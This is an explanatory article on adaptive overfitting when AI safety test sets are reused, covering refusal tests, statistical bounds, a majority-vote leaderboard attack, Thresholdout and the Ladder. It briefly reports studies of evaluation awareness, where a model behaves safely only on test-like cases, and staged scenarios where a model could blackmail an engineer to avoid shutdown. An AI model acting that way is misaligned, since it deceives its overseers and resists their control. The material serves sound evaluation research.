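# Adaptive overfitting from repeated reuse of held-out safety test sets

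## How can a test set stop being held out if nobody trains on it?

A held-out test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of a model's training data and use to estimate how the model will behave on cases it has not seen. The estimate assumes that the test set had no influence on the model. Developers can break that assumption without training on any of the test examples. They look at a result, change something and test again on the same examples, and after enough rounds the score partly reflects changes that happened to suit those examples. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive overfitting. An early formal treatment, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), warned that repeated adaptive reuse can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out set.

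The problem matters for AI safety because companies that build language models use the same kind of test to estimate how often a model will help with a harmful request or misbehave when it has the chance. They also cite the results as evidence that their safety training worked.

### Training, validation and test sets

A model learns by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit a training set. It may fit those examples much better than new ones, so its performance on them is poor evidence of how it will perform on others. Developers therefore hold out two other sets of examples. They use the validation set to choose between models or settings, such as how long to train. They are supposed to use the test set only after they have finished choosing.

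Testing a finished model once on an untouched test set gives an unbiased estimate of its failure rate, as Zhang, Lipton and colleagues explain in their textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Suppose the model fails on an unknown fraction *p* of all the cases a source could supply, and a tester draws *n* of them at random and counts the failures. Each case has probability *p* of producing a failure, so the observed failure rate, averaged over all possible draws, equals *p*. The rate from any single draw varies around *p* by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Halving this sampling noise takes four times as many cases, and estimating a failure rate near one half to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 10,000 cases.

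The calculation assumes that the model was fixed before anyone drew the test cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list this independence of test data and model as one of three conditions for a valid estimate. The other two are that the cases are drawn at random from one distribution and that there are enough of them. Reusing the test set removes the independence, even though the cases and their number don't change.

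This problem has been known for decades. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes a 1973 warning from Richard Duda and Peter Hart about "training on the testing data", by which they meant a long series of refinements guided by repeated tests on the same examples. Later authors advised keeping the test set in a vault until the analysis is finished. But in practice, the textbook notes, popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

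### One refusal test through a development cycle

Suppose a company writes 300 harmful requests and measures a model's violation rate on them. The violation rate is the share of test cases the model fails, which here means the share of requests it helps with. Engineers keep the requests out of the training data and search the data to make sure. The first model helps with 36 requests, a violation rate of 12 percent. That estimate is unbiased, with noise of about four percentage points either way.

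Developers then start improving the model, which involves a series of looks at the test set. A look is one occasion when a result from the test set reaches a person or program that makes development choices.

The next training run saves ten intermediate copies of the model, known as checkpoints. A script runs the refusal test on each and keeps the one with the fewest violations. If all ten are equally good and would fail on 8 percent of requests from this source, the expected count is 24 violations in 300 requests. Chance alone would move the counts by about five in either direction, and the lowest of the ten would typically be near 17. The script would then pass on a checkpoint whose violation rate appears to be below 6 percent, before any person had seen a result. Checkpoints from one run share many of their failures, so the real distortion would be smaller, though in the same direction.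 Such code is common. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) notes that the official example for PyTorch, a widely used software library, scores the model on the test set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. It also notes that some well-known language-model results come from the same examples that were used to choose the checkpoint. The paper measured the inflation from tuning on the test set by training 36,000 models, and found that it was real but often small compared with other sources of noise.

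The team next decides how much refusal training to include. It trains four versions with different shares of refusal examples and keeps the one that helps with only 12 of the 300 requests. The test has now influenced the mix of training data, although the data contains none of the test's requests. To guard against this, the developers of the open language model Tülu 3 did not look at scores on a set of unseen evaluations during development, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). They could then see later how far their decisions about data mixtures, algorithms and settings had overfitted to the evaluations they did watch. The unseen set covered every skill they tested except safety.

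An engineer now reads the 12 failures and notices that seven of them present the harmful request as fiction. The engineer writes 2,000 new training examples in which a model declines requests framed this way. A text search would find no overlap between these examples and the test. But the examples target a weakness that these 300 requests exposed, and include nothing for weaknesses that another 300 might have exposed. The model probably improves on fictional framings in general, but its score improves more than its behaviour does because the new training targeted failures that the test counts. The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) describes a similar pattern in public safety benchmarks, in which developers fix the prompts that used to cause trouble and the models end up "seemingly safe".

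Turning failures into training data is good engineering if the developer scores the final model on something else. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a training loop of this kind for guard models, which monitor AI agents for unsafe actions. They used errors on a validation set to decide what new tasks and training data to generate. They kept the external safety benchmarks for the final evaluation and state that they did not use them to select checkpoints, tune prompts, find hard cases or expand the training data. They did use published benchmark papers to inform their list of threats, so the ideas behind a benchmark, but not its examples or labels, could still reach the guard model.

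The last route is the decision to stop. Suppose the company set a target of 2 percent, or six violations. One round gives nine, so work continues. The next gives five, so the team stops and reports a violation rate of 1.7 percent. If the count had been eight, the team would have run another round. Because the team keeps working after an unlucky result and stops after a lucky one, the final rate always meets the target.

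*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in the development of a tool for disguising names in documents. Its developers built a new held-out set for each version of the tool, which is far more protection than the imaginary company had, so each result was an unbiased estimate for the version it tested. But they say their procedure had an implicit stopping rule, "continue until a set passes", and warn that every cycle fitted the tool more closely to the program that generated their test documents. They committed in advance to publishing the result on the seventh set whatever it was, and the tool missed some of its thresholds on that set.

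Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that an aggregate score is enough to carry information from the test to the model, provided it repeatedly influences selection or stopping. Hiding the individual requests from the engineers would therefore only prevent information from reaching the model through new training data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, says a test set stops being held out when a team modifies its model because of a score it has seen. One of his examples is a company's internal benchmark for testing improvements before deployment. How large the error can become and how closely real safety teams resemble this imaginary one are separate questions from whether the error exists.

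### Four problems that look similar

Adaptive overfitting is the gap between a model's score on a reused test set and its score on fresh examples from the same source, when choices made after seeing earlier results cause that gap. Examples are fresh if they are newly collected and their results have influenced no earlier decision about the model. The company could ask the same writers, under the same instructions, for 300 more requests. If the final model helps with 15 of them instead of five, adaptive overfitting is a plausible explanation.

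Another possible cause is contamination, where test examples or close copies of them appear in the training data. A contractor hired to write refusal examples might find 40 of the test requests in a shared folder and paste them in. The model would then do well on those 40 but no better on new ones, as it would after adaptive overfitting. A fresh test set therefore can't distinguish the two problems, though searching the training data often can.

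Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of cases in one set and those in another, or in real use. The 300 requests might all be single messages in English, while users spread a harmful request over a long conversation in Portuguese. Another 300 single English messages would not reveal the problem. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with makers of safety benchmarks, who knew about this threat and a related one, that people's idea of safe behaviour changes as they get used to the models. They usually did not update their benchmarks in response.

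A test can also measure the wrong thing. Wahi reports that, in one case, automatically revising a model's instructions raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revised instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at its task of identifying defects did not change. Fresh examples scored by the same judge would still have produced the inflated pass rate.

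Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model might refuse all 300 requests because they read like test questions, then help a user who asks for the same thing naturally. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines staged scenarios in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. As a precaution, the researchers mostly experimented on models whose initial training predated publication of those scenarios, so the models could not have read about them. A model might still guess from the details of a scene that it was staged.

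### The gap as a sum

The company reported a violation rate of 1.7 percent. Suppose that when actual users make harmful requests, the model helps with 9 percent of them. The difference splits into two parts:

(real use − reported) = (fresh − reported) + (real use − fresh)

"Fresh" is the violation rate on new examples from the same source as the original test. The adaptivity gap is (fresh − reported), and the distribution gap is (real use − fresh). If the fresh rate is 5 percent, the total gap of 7.3 points consists of an adaptivity gap of 3.3 points and a distribution gap of 4. The formula is only arithmetic, since the fresh rate cancels, but the two gaps need different remedies. A new test set written to the old instructions corrects the adaptivity gap but not the distribution gap.

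The split follows *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which used it to analyse new versions of two image test sets. The paper also includes a term for sampling noise, because the fresh rate can only be estimated from a finite fresh set. The larger new set had 10,000 images, which kept the noise to about one point. A safety test of 300 cases is much less precise. A count of 15 violations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 2.5 to 7.5 percent, so the adaptivity gap in the example could be under one point or close to six.

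Contamination also increases the (fresh − reported) term, so that term measures adaptive overfitting only if the training data don't contain the test cases. Distribution shift contributes to the (real use − fresh) term, as does evaluation awareness when the model can recognise test cases as tests but takes real ones to be real. If the same flawed judge scores every term, the sum doesn't include the judge's error.

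How the fresh set is made also matters. Recht and colleagues had to build theirs years later by imitating the original procedure, and they caution that this makes it impossible, for a single model, to distinguish the adaptivity gap from an accidental difference between the old and new collections. It is cleaner to collect a larger set at the outset, split it at random and hide one half for years. They knew of no such hidden half for either image benchmark. A company writing its own refusal test would have had to write 600 requests and lock away 300.

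### Held out from the data, held out from the decisions

"Held out" can refer to two different properties. A test set is held out from the training data if none of its examples, or close copies of them, went into training. It is held out from the developer's decisions if none of its results influenced a choice about the model. The imaginary refusal test stayed held out from the training data, but it was no longer held out from the developer's decisions once the script used its results to pick a checkpoint. From then on it was effectively a validation set. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping several test sets and using the old one as a validation set after each round.

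A test set can also be held out from every decision but not from the training data, as when a web crawl picks up a public benchmark before the developer has ever run it. A text search can check for overlap with the training data, but establishing that a test stayed out of the decisions requires a record of who saw which result and what they did next, which outsiders rarely have. Keeping a test private does not guarantee that it stayed out of the decisions, because the people who make them may also hold the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that private test sets reduce leakage but also limit what outsiders can audit.

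The distinction matters most for safety transfer claims, in which a developer claims that safety training improved behaviour in situations unlike those trained on. Arguments that a model is safe rely heavily on such claims, since no developer can train on every situation a model will meet. The usual evidence is a good result on a test that does not resemble the training data. If the test was held out from that data, the model cannot have learned the answers, but the developer may have tried many training recipes and kept the one that did best on the test. In that case, part of the result comes from this selection and will not carry over to other situations.

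Kutasov and colleagues report that training a model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma made it misbehave less in honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. The training conversations look nothing like these scenarios. But the researchers describe iterating through many variants of their datasets as one of the most important elements of the work, and they compared variants by their honeypot results, so those results influenced the choice of training data. They also checked some of the models on a separate automated alignment assessment, a broad audit in which one AI model probes another in many scenarios and a model grades the transcripts. That check is stronger evidence of transfer than the honeypot scores, to the extent that its results did not also influence the choice of dataset.

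## How wrong can a reused test set be in the worst case?

The error that reuse can cause depends partly on how many models a developer scores on the same test set, but much more on whether earlier scores influence later models. If a developer fixes 40 models in advance and scores them all on 300 test cases, the largest error will very probably stay below about 11 percentage points. If each score can influence the next model, the same kind of argument only limits the error to 61 points, a bound too loose to be useful.

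### Models fixed in advance

Start with a single model, fixed before anyone draws the test cases. An inequality named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits how far its observed violation rate is likely to be from its true rate. For *n* cases drawn at random,

P(|observed − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

where ε is the size of the error. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

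ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

With 300 cases and δ = 0.05, ε is 7.8 points, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the observed rate is within 7.8 points of the true one. The inequality holds for any true rate, so this margin is wider than necessary for models that rarely fail. If a model truly fails on 5 percent of cases, about 95 percent of test sets this size will give a rate within 2.5 points of the true one.

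A union bound extends the guarantee to several models. It relies on the fact that the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. For *k* models fixed in advance, the chance that any observed rate is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2*k*e^(−2*n*ε²), as Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder*. The limit on the error becomes

ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

For 40 models, the limit is 11.1 points. It grows slowly because *k* appears only inside the logarithm, reaching 13.3 points for 1,000 models and 17.1 for a million.

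Testing more models therefore requires relatively few extra cases, while estimating error rates more precisely requires many. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, calculate that estimating one model's error rate to within one point with 99 percent confidence takes 26,492 cases. Testing ten models fixed in advance takes about 38,000 cases if they share a test set, and 380,000 if a new one is collected for each model.

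Exact probabilities give better guarantees than Hoeffding's inequality. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated exact probabilities for a test set of 50,000 images and models with a true accuracy of 75.6 percent. A developer could test 257,397 such models, all fixed in advance, and still be 95 percent confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee this for only about 550 models.

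### Keeping the best of 40

The union bound covers all 40 models at once, so it also covers whichever one the company decides to keep. But the winner's error will not be zero on average, as it would be for a single model. Suppose each of the 40 candidates truly has a violation rate of 5 percent. Suppose also that their failures are independent, meaning that one candidate's failure on a request gives no information about whether another will fail on it. The expected count is 15 violations in 300 requests, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The lowest of the 40 counts averages 7.5, a violation rate of 2.5 percent. (A quick calculation with the normal curve gives 2.3 percent, which is slightly too low because the real distribution of counts is skewed.)

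The company would report about half the true rate. On 300 new requests, the same model would average 15 violations. Choosing that model would do no harm, since the other candidates were just as likely to fail.

Both assumptions make the effect larger than it would usually be. If some candidates are truly safer than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Candidates from one company also share many of their failures, as the ten checkpoints did. If half the variance in the counts is common to all the candidates, the winner's advantage from luck shrinks by about 30 percent. If the candidates behave identically, it disappears. As Mania and colleagues point out, the union bound does not account for this similarity, because it adds the chances of error as if no two models could be wrong on the same draw.

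Selection also changes the meaning of a perfect score. A model with true violation rate *p* passes 300 independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. For a single model fixed in advance, zero failures in 300 cases therefore gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 1 percent on the true rate.

For the best of 40 candidates, the relevant probability is the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score. If they are independent and share the same true rate, this is

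1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)^300)^40

If a company tests 40 candidates on the same 300 cases, and each truly fails on 1 percent of requests, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one shows no failures, assuming independent results. That chance falls to 5 percent only when the true failure rate is about 2.2 percent, so the 95 percent upper limit is more than double the 1 percent limit for a single candidate. A union bound gives the same figure, to one decimal place, without assuming independence. A reader who sees a report of zero failures in 300 cases therefore needs to know how many candidates the company tested.

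### When one score influences the next model

These calculations assume that the company chose its 40 models before it saw any scores. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the problem of testing many models from the problem of choosing later models after seeing earlier results. The union bound solves only the first problem.

Suppose the first model does badly on the 300 requests, so the engineers add more refusal data. If the company had happened to draw easier requests, the engineers would have worked on something else, and the second model would have been different. The second model therefore depends on which requests are in the test set. Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that would have been the same for any draw, so it does not apply to the second model.

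A union bound can still give a valid limit if it covers every model the company might have built. Hubis and colleagues represent these possibilities as a tree. The first score has 301 possible values, from 0 to 300 violations, and each could lead to a different second model. Each second model could lead to 301 different third models, and so on, giving 301^39 possible versions of the fortieth. Replacing *k* with the number of models in the whole tree gives a limit of 61 points. If the fortieth model has an observed violation rate of 5 percent, the bound only rules out true rates above 66 percent. If it has no observed violations, a similar calculation gives a 95 percent upper limit of 53 percent on the true rate, compared with 1 percent for a single model fixed in advance.

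This tree covers the case where the engineers see only the total number of violations. If they can also see which requests the model failed on, one look has 2^300 possible outcomes. One such look raises the limit for the next model to 59 points, almost as high as after 39 looks at the total, so engineers who read the individual failures lose the guarantee almost immediately.

An upper limit of 61 points does not prove that errors anywhere near that size can happen. That takes a strategy that produces them.

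### A high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe such a strategy for a test with a hidden answer key. It uses only the scores. Suppose a company uses 300 transcripts to test monitors that label each transcript safe or unsafe. To make the error easy to see, suppose also that coin flips decided the correct labels. Nothing in the transcripts predicts the labels, so every possible monitor has a true accuracy of 50 percent.

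The attacker submits 40 lists of random labels and receives a score for each. On average, a list gets 150 labels right, with a standard deviation of 8.7. When a list scores below half, the attacker reverses every label in it, so a list with 143 correct labels becomes one with 157. The 40 lists then average about 157 correct labels, or 52.3 percent. Finally, the attacker combines the 40 lists into one by majority vote on each transcript, breaking ties at random.

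Each vote has a 52.3 percent chance of being right, and the 40 votes on a transcript are independent. Their majority is right about 61 percent of the time, because combining many slightly informed votes is more accurate than relying on any one of them. (The match with the 61-point limit above is a coincidence.) On fresh transcripts the lists contain no information, so the majority is right 50 percent of the time. In the published version of the attack, the attacker discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which wastes half the information and lowers the accuracy to about 58 percent.

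Simply keeping the best of the 40 random lists would give about 56 percent. The gap between the two strategies widens as the attacker submits more lists:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 56% | 50% |
| 40 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| 160 | 58% | 72% | 50% |
| 300 | 58% | 79% | 50% |

With 40 lists, the vote's test score exceeds its true accuracy by 11.4 points on average. For models fixed in advance, an error of more than 11.1 points should occur at most one time in 20. Here it occurs roughly half the time, which confirms that the earlier guarantee does not cover a model built from previous scores.

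When *k* is well below *n*, the excess over 50 percent is about √(*k*/*n*)/π, so four times as many lists double it. For models fixed in advance, the error limit grows only with √(ln *k*), and doubling it requires raising *k* to roughly the fourth power. Blum and Hardt proved that the excess from their attack is at least a constant multiple of √(*k*/*n*), with probability two thirds. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves a nearly matching upper limit for an attacker who starts with no information about the answers. When *k* is small compared with *n*, such an attacker cannot beat √(*k*/*n*) by more than a logarithmic factor on a test with two possible answers per case. Tests with more possible answers are harder to exploit.

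The attacker can prepare all 40 random lists before seeing any scores, since only the final vote depends on them. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, showed that the same is true of the best possible strategies, up to logarithmic factors. A developer who tests many variants at once and then combines the ones that did well has taken the only adaptive step the attack requires.

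With enough exact scores, an attacker can work out the whole answer key. The problem resembles the board game Mastermind, in which a player deduces a hidden pattern from how many positions each guess gets right. Feldman and colleagues explain that, according to results from the 1960s, a test set of *n* cases takes on the order of *n*/log *n* guesses, which is fewer than the number of cases. For 300 cases with two possible answers there are 2^300 possible keys, and a simple count shows that an attacker needs at least 37 scores to tell them all apart. By the fortieth score, the possible sequences of scores already outnumber the possible keys, which is why the union bound over the tree is so weak.

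Rounding the scores slightly does not stop the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt's theorem holds even if the reported scores are wrong by up to 1/√*n*, which is 5.8 points for 300 cases. They also tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard modelled on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. It scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 random labels and rounded the scores to five decimal places. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000 labels counted. The final list got a strongly inflated score on those labels and was right about half the time on the other 8,000.

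No developer trying to build a good monitor would submit random labels, and researchers who later rebuilt well-known test sets found much smaller errors than these. The attack also doesn't transfer directly to a refusal test, where the right response to every request is to refuse and so there is no hidden answer key. The worst case on a refusal test comes from access to the requests. A model that refused the 300 test requests and helped with every other harmful request would have a violation rate of zero on the test and 100 percent on fresh requests.

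### Limits on any way of reporting scores

The majority vote works because the test returns exact or nearly exact scores. The owner of a test set could instead alter the scores before releasing them, for example by adding random noise. Could some method of reporting scores stay accurate whatever the developer did?

Suppose an analyst repeatedly asks what share of all cases have some property, such as being a case that a particular model fails, and a method must estimate each answer from *n* sample cases. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that if each question can depend on the earlier answers, no method that runs in a reasonable time can stay accurate for more than about *n*³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about *n*².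 If the analyst instead fixes the questions in advance, reporting the sample averages works for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with *n*.

Both proofs describe an analyst who gradually discovers which cases are in the sample. The analyst's questions use a fingerprinting code, a technique developed for tracing pirated films and software. A seller puts a different pattern of hidden marks in each customer's copy, so that the marks in a pirated copy identify someone who leaked it. In the proofs, the possible test cases take the place of the customers. Accurate answers have to reflect the cases in the sample, so over many questions they reveal which cases those are. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, about *n*² questions identify one case. The analyst then leaves that case out of the next round of questions and repeats the process until almost the whole sample is known. The analyst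 can then easily find a question for which the remaining unknown cases are too few to support an accurate answer. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that identifies all the cases with about *n*² questions in total.

The proofs also use encryption so that the answering method can't learn anything useful from the parts of a question about cases outside its sample. They therefore rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Steinke and Ullman also prove a version that doesn't limit the answering method's computing power, which applies when each case has very many features relative to the sample size.

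The theorems describe how the limit grows with *n* and leave out constant factors, so a developer with 300 cases cannot treat *n*² (90,000) or *n*³ (27 million) as a safe number of looks. The analyst in the proofs also knows the true distribution of cases and designs every question to extract the sample, which is very different from ordinary development. The results do rule out any practical method of reporting scores that would protect a test set against every possible sequence of questions, but weaker protection is possible. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that adding noise to the answers allows almost *n*² adaptive questions, whereas exact averages can fail after a number of questions proportional to *n*.

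### The same error in an ordinary analysis

Large errors can arise without an attacker. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which an analyst has *n* samples of *d* measurements, all random noise with a true average of zero. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is positive or negative, reverses the measurements with negative averages, and combines them all into one index, as the attacker did with the random lists. The index's true average is also zero, but its expected average on the same data is √(2*d*/(π*n*)) standard deviations, or 0.29 with 300 samples and 40 measurements.

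*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* reports a larger simulation of a common way to build a classifier. The researchers generated 20,000 examples and split them evenly into a training set and a held-out set. Each example had 10,000 attributes drawn at random from a normal distribution and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip. The attributes had no relationship to the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent.

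The simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set and then on the held-out set. The analyst kept an attribute if its correlation had the same sign on both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero on both. Of these, the analyst combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier, weighting each attribute only by the sign of its correlation. The analyst then measured the classifier's accuracy on the same held-out set.

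Over 100 runs, the classifier's average accuracy on the held-out set was more than 63 percent, with a standard deviation of less than half a point. Checking each attribute on held-out data removed most of the useless ones, but about 5 percent of purely random attributes, or roughly 500 out of 10,000, pass such a check by luck. Their average correlation with the label on the held-out set is only about 0.015, but 500 of them combined are enough to raise the measured accuracy from 50 to 63 percent.

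Developers usually detect overfitting by comparing the training and held-out scores. In this simulation the training accuracy was also just over 63 percent, so the comparison would not have revealed the overfitting.

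## Can a test set be reused safely?

Developers can reuse a test set safely if each use reveals little enough about its cases. The simulated analyst overfitted after seeing exact held-out correlations for all 10,000 attributes. Several methods prevent this by putting a program between the developer and the test set. The program computes the exact score but returns a less informative result. With enough test cases, these results stay accurate however the developer uses them, but with 300 cases the guarantees are weak.

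### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduced a program of this kind called Thresholdout. The developer can use the training set freely, but can only reach the held-out set through the program. Whoever runs it chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget, which is the number of times the program may reveal a held-out score. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero, so small values are the most common. The program works as follows:

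1. Add noise to the threshold.
2. When the developer submits a model, refuse to answer if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise, find the difference between the model's training score and its held-out score.
4. Compare that difference with the noisy threshold, after adding a new draw of noise for this comparison.
5. If the difference is smaller, return the training score and leave the budget alone.
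6. If the difference is larger, return the held-out score plus noise, subtract one from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.

Suppose a company tests monitors that label transcripts safe or unsafe, with a threshold of four percentage points. One monitor is right on 91 percent of the training transcripts and 90 percent of the held-out ones. The gap is below the threshold, so the program returns the training score of 91 percent. The developer already knew that score and learns only that the held-out score is close to it. A second monitor scores 97 percent in training and 84 percent on the held-out set. This gap exceeds the threshold, so the program returns 84 percent plus a little noise and uses up part of the budget. Without noise on the threshold, a developer could work out a held-out score by submitting slightly different models and seeing which ones crossed the threshold.

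The proof works for any comparison figure supplied in advance, not just a training score. A team could therefore submit its own prediction of a violation rate and use up budget only when the prediction was badly wrong.

The researchers repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04. A random attribute's correlations with the label in the training and held-out sets typically differ by about 0.014. This is well below the threshold, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training correlation, and the analyst learned almost nothing about the held-out set. A classifier built from the 500 strongest training correlations would be right on roughly 70 percent of the training examples and half of the held-out ones. That difference is far above the threshold, and Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, whereas ordinary reuse had given 63 percent.

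In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had a weak but real relationship to the label, enough for an ideal classifier to label about 61 percent of cases correctly. The analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout, so Thresholdout did not hide the real pattern.

### Why privacy prevents overfitting

Thresholdout's guarantee comes from differential privacy, a standard that researchers developed for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets *S* and *S*′ that differ in a single case, and for any set of outcomes,

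P(outcome from *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome from *S*′)

With ε = 0.05, replacing one case can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 5 percent.

Suppose a company develops a model using only private answers about 300 test requests. If it replaced one request with a fresh one and repeated the whole development, it would end up with any given model with almost the same probability as before. The final model would therefore be almost as likely to fail on the removed request, now unseen, as when that request was in the test set. The same holds for each of the 300 requests, so on average the model can't do much better on the test than on unseen requests.

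This argument bounds only the average error. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues give a stronger result in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. If an ε-differentially private process produces a model, the chance that the model's score is off by more than ε is at most 6e^(−ε²*n*). This bound is only moderately weaker than Hoeffding's inequality for a model fixed in advance.

The result applies to any developer, because anything computed from private answers is also private. An engineer can study the answers for a month and design the next model around them without weakening the guarantee. But each new answer adds to the total privacy loss, so the program needs a limit on that total.

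In theory, this lets a developer submit a number of models that grows exponentially with the number of test cases, as long as fewer than roughly *n*² of them overfit the training data. But the constants are large. Suppose a developer wants to submit 40 models with a budget of one, and wants 95 percent confidence that every answer is within five points of the truth. The theorem then requires about five million test cases, whereas collecting a fresh test set for each model would take about 59,000 in total.

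The researchers say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 held-out examples and less noise than the proof requires. But Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) observed in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that worst-case guarantees are often no better than splitting the data and using a new part for each question. They designed confidence intervals that depend on the questions an analyst asks and can be orders of magnitude tighter.

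### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard only needs to show the best score so far, which is an easier task than Thresholdout's. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this task. The organiser picks a step size, such as one percentage point. The Ladder then computes each new model's error rate on the test set. If that rate is lower than the best reported rate by more than one step, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best.

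Suppose the best reported violation rate is 8 percent. A model that scores 7.4 percent or 30 percent gets the answer "8 percent". A model that scores 6.7 percent gets the answer "7 percent" and becomes the new best.

This defeats the majority-vote attack, which relies on knowing which random lists scored slightly above half. The Ladder identifies only the lists that set a new record. Among *k* random lists, only about log *k* do so, and the attacker therefore gains at most about √(log *k*/*n*) instead of √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to use only the record-setting lists and tried it on 4,000 simulated labels. The Ladder's score stayed within the error that chance alone would produce among that many random lists.

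The hardness results from the last section do not apply to the Ladder, because it estimates only the lowest true error rate among the models so far, not the error rate of every model. With a well-chosen step size, the estimate's error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and no method can do better than about √(log *k*/*n*). The Ladder's guarantee is still weak for small tests. With 300 cases and 40 models, the best step size leaves a margin of about 48 percentage points.

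Choosing the step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets its own. It compares the new model with the previous best on each request and accepts the new one only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference, which a net gain of one request never is. Suppose the previous best failed on 12 of 300 requests and a new model fails on nine. If all nine are among the earlier 12, the program accepts the improvement. If the new model instead fixed eight failures and introduced five, the program reports the old score again, because the changes in both directions make the standard error larger than the improvement.

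Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic. It relies on a normal approximation that works poorly when error rates are close to zero, which is where developers want violation rates to be.

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder by replaying 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly identical to Kaggle's, with a few swaps among the top ten that were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort rankings that are already reliable.

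### Counting what the developer could have learned

The Ladder's proof counts the different sequences of answers a developer could have received. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, present the general form of this argument, which goes back to Dwork and colleagues' work in 2015. Suppose test results can influence the final model only through a message, and the message must come from a list of *M* possibilities fixed before anyone draws the test cases. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed failure rate of the final model is within

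ε = √(ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*))

of its true rate. This is the earlier formula for *k* models fixed in advance, with *M* in place of *k*. Each possible message leads to one particular model, which someone could in principle have worked out without the test set, so the same union bound applies.

Under the theorem, the margin of error widens as more information about the test set gets out. A message of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible values, and the margin must hold for all of them. For 300 cases and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 7.8 points if no information gets out, 13.3 points for ten bits and 22.9 points for 40.

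Bertran and colleagues apply this to a version of the Ladder that returns a single bit for each model, which says whether it beat the best so far. The developer must fix two limits in advance, one on the number of submissions and one on the number of improvements, and stop on reaching either. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the developer's whole knowledge of the test set consists of which submissions were improvements. The first one always is, since there is nothing to beat. The other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible histories for the seventh improvement. In general, the margin for the *j*th improvement is

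ε_*j* = √(ln(2*N_j*/δ_*j*) / (2*n*)), where *N_j* is the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 submissions from *T* − 1

Here *T* is the limit on submissions, and δ_*j* is the share of the allowed error probability given to that improvement. Dividing 5 percent equally among seven improvements gives these margins:

| Test cases | Margin at first improvement | Margin at seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
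| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 300 | 9.7 points | 19.2 points |

If the developer instead saw the exact number of violations on a 300-case test each time, the same kind of argument would give a margin of 69 points for the fiftieth model. One-bit answers are therefore a large improvement, and they need not slow development much, since AI research agents found equally good models whether they received only this bit or exact scores.

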